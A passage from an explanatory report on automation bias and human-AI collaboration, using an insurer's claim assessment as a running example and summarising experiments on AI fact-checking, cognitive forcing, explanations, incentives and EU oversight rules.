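| Another call isn't worth the effort, even counting everyone it affects | Nothing | Forcing her to make more calls |
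| The call isn't worth the effort to her, but it is to others | Rewards, audits or easier ways to check | More information about the AI |
| Her attention has drifted | A task that makes her engage with the account | A more precise confidence score |
| She misjudges what a pass means | A clearer display | Reminders to concentrate |

### Five ways to use an AI fact-checker

The fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* is unusual because Agarwal and colleagues predicted how well several policies would work before testing them. They first asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database built from Wikipedia in which 65% of the statements were true. With each statement, participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, of how likely the statement was to be true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for instance,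 about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true. The model had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

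The researchers summarised all this in a function V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's assessment x. V is a measured version of the curve G in Chen and colleagues' model, which also gives decision quality for each starting belief. V already includes the effects of reduced effort and misweighing, so the researchers could predict how a policy would perform without modelling either.

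If V is convex, more detail about the AI's assessment can only help, so it is best to show people the exact assessment. For example, if people knew only that 65% of statements were true, their predicted accuracy would be 67.3%. If the AI instead sorted the statements into three groups, in which 24%, 57% and 81% were true, predicted accuracy would be 73%, 64% and 79%, or 73.2% across all statements. The estimated V was close to convex. If people's effort had dropped sharply when the AI was confident, V might not have been convex, and there would have been a case for hiding some of the AI's assessment, as in the theory of weakening an AI to keep people working.

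In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. Time is averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided by itself.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
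| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without its assessments | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| People decide everything and see one of three ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People decide everything without the AI's assessments | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |

When people had to make every decision, the AI's assessments raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Letting the AI decide the confident cases added another 2.6 points and more than halved the time people spent. Once the AI decided those cases, showing people its assessments of the remaining statements made little difference. Three ratings also worked about as well as exact probabilities, so an insurer probably has little to gain from refining a displayed percentage.

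People took about 8% less time when they saw the exact assessments than when they saw none. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right from their own evidence alone. The loss of effort lowered this accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

Overconfidence lowered people's accuracy more than mistakes in weighing the AI did. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false, even though the screen showed them the right answer after every statement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's excessive trust in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how they weighed the AI would add only 0.1.

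By contrast, the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If that hypothesis is right, an insurer's training might need to show experienced assessors the AI's record and new assessors their own record.

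### When the AI has seen only one input

GPT-4o assessed whole statements, whereas the insurer's AI assesses only documents. The insurer's AI might be 99% confident that an invoice is genuine when the claim is only 50% likely to be good, as in case A. If the insurer let the AI decide whenever it was confident, the insurer would pay every claim whose documents passed, and half of those claims would be bad.

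Refusals are safer to automate. If the AI never makes mistakes, a failed check is enough to refuse the claim, and refusing it automatically stops a distrustful assessor from spending time on it. A real document check would need a way for honest claimants to appeal.

Even if the insurer converted the AI's confidence in the documents into a probability that the whole claim is good, the fact-checking method might fail, because it assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Two claims could each be 60% likely to be good. In one, the documents are certainly genuine and the account is in doubt, so a thorough investigation could establish whether the claim is good. In the other, the account is certainly true and the documents are in doubt, so calling the claimant could not make the assessor more than 60% sure. A rule based on the 60% would treat these claims alike,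 so the insurer would have to measure how much assessors can find out for each combination of doubts.

V also reflects how people behave under their current incentives. In case B at λ = 1, the assessor pays every passed claim without looking, so an insurer that measured her accuracy would conclude that it could automate those payments at no loss. It would overlook what she could achieve if she had a reason to phone.

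### Explanations and the effort of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, leaving little net change. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people spot the AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in such studies took about as much effort as doing the task.

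The maze experiments varied the two separately. In the hardest mazes, it helped to explain the AI's answer with a line showing its route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A list of directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but was tedious to follow, and it worked no better than no explanation. In a final version, the line turned blue where it went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried it.

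Language models produce fluent explanations that can take much longer to check than a line on a maze. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise concludes that a justification needs suitable outside information to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

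The assessor's difficulty is with the claimant's account, and an explanation of why an invoice passed would make only the documents easier to check. Software could help with the account more directly, for instance by transcribing her call and setting the claimant's dates beside those on the invoice. If this reduced λ from 1 to 0.5 in case B, the rational model predicts that she would start investigating passed claims again and judge 88% of them correctly instead of 80%.

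*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyses similar software, which picks out a few features of a case for a person to examine and makes no recommendation. The result depends on whether people allow for how the software chose those features. If it always highlights the most suspicious details, an assessor who forgets this could find every claim suspicious.

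### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they have to think before accepting an AI's answer. An early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

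| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice but barely changed their overall accuracy, which implies they also made less use of good advice. Even with forcing, they did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. They tended to do better in those cases with the systems they liked and trusted less, so a company that chose its software based on staff preferences might pick the wrong one.

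Later results are mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person test of three other ways to reduce reliance: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI at the right times, and some people became more confident after relying on it badly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

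The content of the interruption seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one.

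An insurer could adapt the better question by asking the assessor what would have to be true for the account to be accurate. This is more promising than making her wait, since a delay gives her no reason to think about the account in particular. But the people inspecting circuit boards seem to have performed the steps of a search without noticing defects, and an assessor could similarly type an answer without thinking about the account.

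### Saying what the AI did not check

If the assessor assumes that a pass covers the account, the obvious remedy is to tell her that it doesn't. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a similar message on 664 people who estimated house prices (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2022). Everyone saw eight facts about each house and the prediction of a model that lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of materials and finish. One group was not told about the missing facts, another was told at the start, and a third also saw a reminder with every house.

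The repeated reminders made people's estimates follow a combination of the model's prediction and the missing facts more closely, mainly because people with a lot of experience browsing homes stopped disregarding the model. But neither message significantly improved accuracy, and the single message at the start made less experienced people's estimates less accurate.

This experiment was large and randomised, but its setting made a benefit hard to show. Participants had only eight facts to consider and learned the true price of each of 12 practice houses, so even those who received no message worked out that bathrooms and materials mattered. The missing facts were also already on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether such a message would persuade anyone to phone for them.

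In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, telling people which features an algorithm used improved predictions. A third experiment went further by discouraging people from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's. It encouraged them to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction using only information the algorithm didn't have, and error fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. People's judgements contain random error, and asking only how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast lets less of that error into the result than asking for a complete forecast.

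The two-input decision suits this approach because the rule for combining the inputs is known. The insurer could ask the assessor only whether the account is true, and let the software pay the claim if the documents are also in order. She could no longer pay a claim with forged documents because the claimant was convincing, or hesitate to reject a false account because the invoice was in order. The change would correct mistakes in combining the evidence, but it would not make her search harder for evidence.

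The screen should also show the probability that the claim is good. "Documents genuine, account not checked" is true in both cases A and B, but the assessor has more reason to phone if half of such claims turn out to be good than if 80% do.

### Whether to show the result before or after

Asking people for their own judgement first protects that judgement from the AI's influence, but it doesn't ensure that they use the AI well afterwards. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it had no detectable advantage over a delay.

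Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person, also working independently, decides if they disagree. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, the researchers calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, people who saw its advice changed their minds in only 34% of cases, whereas a second person sided with the AI in 71%. The second person rejected the AI's mistakes less often (47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice), but the AI was right 77% of the time.

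The method needs that second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of the improvement may come from extra human work. A fairer test would give the advised person a colleague too. The researchers also reconstructed the method's results from decisions people had already made. Staff who knew that a colleague might settle the case could behave differently.

The assessor would waste effort if she worked before the AI. Half of the claims in cases A and B fail the document check, so half of her calls would be about claims that the AI was about to reject. If she found that an account was false and the AI found that the documents were genuine, a colleague would have no disagreement to settle, because both would be right.

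It would be better if the AI first removed the claims whose documents failed its check, and the assessor then recorded her verdict on the claimant's account before seeing any more details about the documents. She would still know that the documents had passed, but a reassuring score could not influence her impression of the claimant. If the score is evidence about the account, the software could factor it in afterwards.

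### Narrowing what remains

An AI can also report a set of possible answers without choosing between them. *Conformal prediction* builds these sets to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The software scores how poorly the true answer fitted the model's prediction in each of many past cases, then finds the cutoff that about 95% of those scores fall below. For a new case, it lists every possible answer that scores below that cutoff.

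Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who has little time to assess a photograph of a skin condition. A short list could focus her attention on a few diagnoses, but it would not tell her which is most likely. The 95% chance that a list contains the right diagnosis is also an average over many cases. If 80% of the photographs are clear and 20% are blurred, the lists could contain the right diagnosis 99% of the time for clear photographs and only 79% for blurred ones. Hullman and colleagues consider the value of these lists for human decisions still uncertain, partly because there is no single correct way to use them.

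A pass on the documents already works like a prediction set, because the assessor knows from it exactly what to examine. But the set is the same in cases A and B, so here too she needs the odds to decide whether to look.

### Paying for work on the unchecked input

If the assessor understands the pass and sensibly decides not to phone, a better display won't change her mind. The insurer has to make the call easier or more rewarding. The maze experiment on stakes showed that rewards can work.

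The rational model roughly predicts how large the reward must be. In case B at λ = 1, the insurer would have to increase the value of every correct decision by 39% before the assessor examined any claim that passed. To make her 90% sure before deciding, it would have to multiply that value by 2.2. Dean and Neligh's participants responded to rewards much more weakly than the model predicts, so the multiple needed for 90% is probably higher.

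The insurer can use audits to strengthen the incentive where it is needed. Suppose it reinvestigates one in ten of the claims she pays and penalises her for each false account it finds. She would start examining passed claims in case B once the penalty exceeded about 2.6 times what a correct decision is worth to her, according to the formula for unequal stakes. If the insurer audited only one in twenty, the penalty would have to be twice as large. She could also avoid the penalty by refusing doubtful claims, so the insurer should audit refusals too.

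The audit should test whether the assessor judged the claimant's account correctly. Counting calls or minutes would reward her for making calls even if she didn't listen. A bonus for overall accuracy gives her less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, because she can add less to that accuracy. A bonus for correctly judging the accounts in claims that pass the AI's document check largely avoids this problem, since better document checks don't settle whether the claimant is telling the truth.

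Incentives can still be too strong. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, the institution's benefit does not rise steadily as it increases a worker's incentives. For example, if an insurer raised the stakes enough, its workers would do excellent investigations of small pet insurance claims but take a long time to finish them.

### The EU's oversight duty

European law deals with automation bias mainly through awareness. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but this duty does not apply yet. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

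The evidence so far suggests that awareness helps only modestly, since the training in Skitka's experiment reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Similarly, an assessor who has learned to question the AI's verdicts could still overlook a false account, because the AI gives no verdict on it.
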